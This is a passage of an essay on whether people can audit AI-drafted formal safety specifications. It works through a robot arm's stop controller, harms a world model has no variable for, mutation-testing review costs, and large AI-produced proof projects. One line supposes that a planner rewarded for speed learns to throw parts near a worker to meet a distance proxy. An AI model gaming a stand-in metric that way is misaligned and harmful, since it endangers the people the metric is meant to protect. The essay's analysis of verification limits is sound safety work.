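Only the labeled outcomes carry over easily, and they can test a formal specification only if someone has written one.

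Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system when its components are hard to specify. For example, nobody can write a contract for a neural network that recognizes people in camera images, but engineers can still require the vehicle that uses it to avoid collisions. Similarly, the robot arm's stop controller has to keep people safe whatever the network plans. Developers have begun to build checks into such work. The pipeline in *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) rejects AI-written safety specifications that are vacuous or fail to discriminate.

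### A harm the model has no variable for

Suppose the arm welds. The flash can injure the eyes of someone five meters away, but the formula would still hold, because the model of the cell contains only positions, movements and equipment states and has no variable for light.

All the checks miss this fault. Vacuity detection replaces parts of the formula, and the formula has no term for light. Coverage and mutation testing change parts of the modeled system, none of which gives off light. A reference written for the same model also omits light. Even a labeled test can't distinguish the injury from thousands of harmless moments, because the model's variables show only a person standing five meters from a moving arm.

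That last failure can still show the engineer that the model lacks something. If people label one run harmful and another harmless, but the two runs have the same values for every variable, then no formula about these variables can classify both correctly. Someone has to know about the eye injury first, though, so this works only for harms that have already happened or that somebody has imagined.

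Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should include all potential future effects that are relevant to the safety specification. But light is irrelevant to a specification about distance and movement, so the cell's model can satisfy this rule and still omit the flash. A broader specification, such as "the arm never harms anyone", would make light relevant, but it would also require a definition of "harm", a term Dalrymple and colleagues call vague.

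A distance of one meter is a measurable stand-in for safety, and such stand-ins can fail once a system optimizes for them. A planner rewarded for speed might learn to throw parts over the last meter when a worker stands near the tray.

The paper's own examples show how easily a brief description leaves something out. One is a household robot that must clean, fetch things and move safely around people. The description of its world model covers home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot, but doesn't mention how the people behave. The example is only a few lines long, and the paper says elsewhere that world models will often need to include human behavior. A similar omission would be harder to notice in a long AI-written model.

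Software proofs have similar gaps. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the verified program runs on.

A more general objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. But somebody has to estimate that uncertainty, and an engineer who never thought of the welding flash would not have included it in ε. The second is that if AI systems can reliably carry out dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. However, a model inside a dangerous AI system might be accurate but unreadable, and auditors need one they can understand. The third is that every approach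 to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This reply is more persuasive than the second, as a reason to write the assumptions down.

### One property for 239 entry points

The largest verification projects using AI so far have mostly avoided these difficulties by proving narrow properties. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification startup.

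The specifications came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. The programmer who wrote each fuzz test had already decided which functions to run on random inputs and what counts as a failure, so the language model didn't have to invent a requirement. The researchers turned each test's expected result into a formal property that covers all inputs up to a size limit.

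EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 programs, each a fuzz test compiled together with the library code it calls. Each program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or violating an assertion in the test. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant, checked them. The proofs depend on a formal model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, in which each program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory.

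The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof kernel checks them, so nobody has to read them, but an auditor does have to read the definition of a crash, the models of the processor and of Linux, and the fuzz tests. The definition and the models are the same for all 239 entry points. If the auditor needs 40 hours for these shared parts and ten minutes for each fuzz test, the whole audit takes about 80 hours. If each entry point instead had its own detailed specification that took four hours to understand, the audit would take 956 hours.

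A mistake in a shared definition affects every proof, but it is easier to detect. An engineer can add a deliberate memory error to a few programs and confirm that the proofs fail, which tests the definition for all the other programs too. With 239 different specifications, a failed proof for one reveals little about the others.

The property is not vacuous. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

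Never crashing is still a weak property by design. A library that rejected every file without reading it would never crash, so it would pass unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the result. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely cause failures that automated tools can detect. The models also leave out multiple threads, libraries that load while the program is running, and faulty hardware, so the proofs don't cover them.

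Parts of the same project went further and used specifications from an outside source. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal definition of the language's behavior. The researchers then compared the interpreter with CPython, the standard Python interpreter, on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 programs on which they differed were all known edge cases. This comparison tests the specification against a system that people already trust, but an AI system's safety specification seldom has such a counterpart.

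Some of the safety properties that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with are similarly narrow, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens. One audited definition of each could serve many machines, but the steel bar, the caught sleeve and the welding flash are specific to one factory, and the next robot will have a different list.

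### The hours that review would take

Suppose AI systems draft thousands of different safety specifications, and a person has to inspect every surviving mutant. The inspection by Amaral and colleagues gives a starting point for estimating the time this would take. Their 794 Dafny programs had 11,035 survivors in code with postconditions, or about 14 per program, and one person needed 1.7 minutes for each. But the sampled files averaged only 50 lines, and a survivor in a large system may take much longer to understand. In the IronSpec study, confirming one fault in a verified file server took between one and two hours.

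With 13.9 survivors per specification and 1,800 working hours in a year, the totals are:

| Time per survivor | 1,000 specifications | 100,000 specifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 minutes | 390 hours | 22 years of one person's work |
| 15 minutes | 3,500 hours | 190 years |
| 1 hour | 13,900 hours | 770 years |

The total in the first row is manageable, but the total in the last row is manageable only for a large organization. These totals also assume one draft per specification. If the drafting model is allowed to revise and resubmit rejected drafts, each new version can have its own survivors.

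Automatic sorting would help, because many surviving mutants are equivalent mutants. Reviewing only a random sample would show how common weak specifications are, but would probably miss the one that lets a robot hit someone.

Another option is to have AI do the reviewing. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 copied functions from CPython into Lean, line by line. Agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A function counted as finished only after an agent that hadn't written the copy accepted the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. At 14 survivors per function and 1.7 minutes per survivor, a human review of those functions would take about 1,600 hours.

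The project produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory, so the proofs were demanding enough to expose real faults. The tests show that the Lean copies behave like the original code, but not whether the 18,898 theorems about those copies cover what matters. The second agent judges that, and it may share the first agent's misunderstandings.

### Can AI make the review manageable?

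Reading and writing formal specifications takes expertise, but Kleppmann thinks writing one is still far quicker than writing a proof by hand, so people would be better off if they only had to get the specification right. He expects AI agents to help by translating between formal and ordinary language. He accepts that the translation may lose subtleties, but calls this "a manageable risk". Ammann hopes that with the right tools, a small human team could audit the work of a much larger group of agents.

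Dalrymple and colleagues offer the most concrete argument on this side when they suggest that AI could look for cases in which two specifications differ. A safety officer who can't read temporal logic can still say whether the robot arm may move when a person is 0.6 meters from the gripper. Each answer rules out at least one draft, and the officer spends time only on cases where the drafts differ. Tolmach and Klaus add that formalization is useful even without a complete specification. They cite an engineer at Anthropic who asked Claude to formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider such a run very good for finding bugs but say it doesn't yet show that the code is correct.

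Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but doubts that people can check its claims. A person can check a bug report by reproducing the failure, but a proof makes a claim about every possible input, and a mistake in the definitions or in the model of the machine can invalidate that claim. Readers used to trust verified systems such as the seL4 kernel because researchers had staked their reputations on them, reviewers had examined them, and other people had built on them, though even these systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, and the number of expert reviewers has not kept up.

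The two sides disagree more about which faults are common than about the tools. Comparing drafts works only when the drafts differ. If every draft measures distance from the arm and none has a variable for light, the comparison produces no case about the welding flash, and the safety officer never gets a question about it. Nobody has measured how often AI-drafted safety specifications share such gaps, so Kleppmann's "manageable" is a prediction.

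Keles also argues that correctness becomes harder to define as software gets closer to its users, just as a car's seats have less clear requirements than its engine. By that measure, correctness is easier to define for the stop controller than for the chatbot's advice. He recommends naming the property that was proved and everything the proof assumes, instead of calling software "formally verified". For the robot arm, the claim would be that the arm stays still whenever a person is within one meter of any part of it, provided that nobody moves faster than 1.6 meters per second and the brakes work within half a second. A factory inspector who read that claim might notice that it doesn't mention the steel bar.
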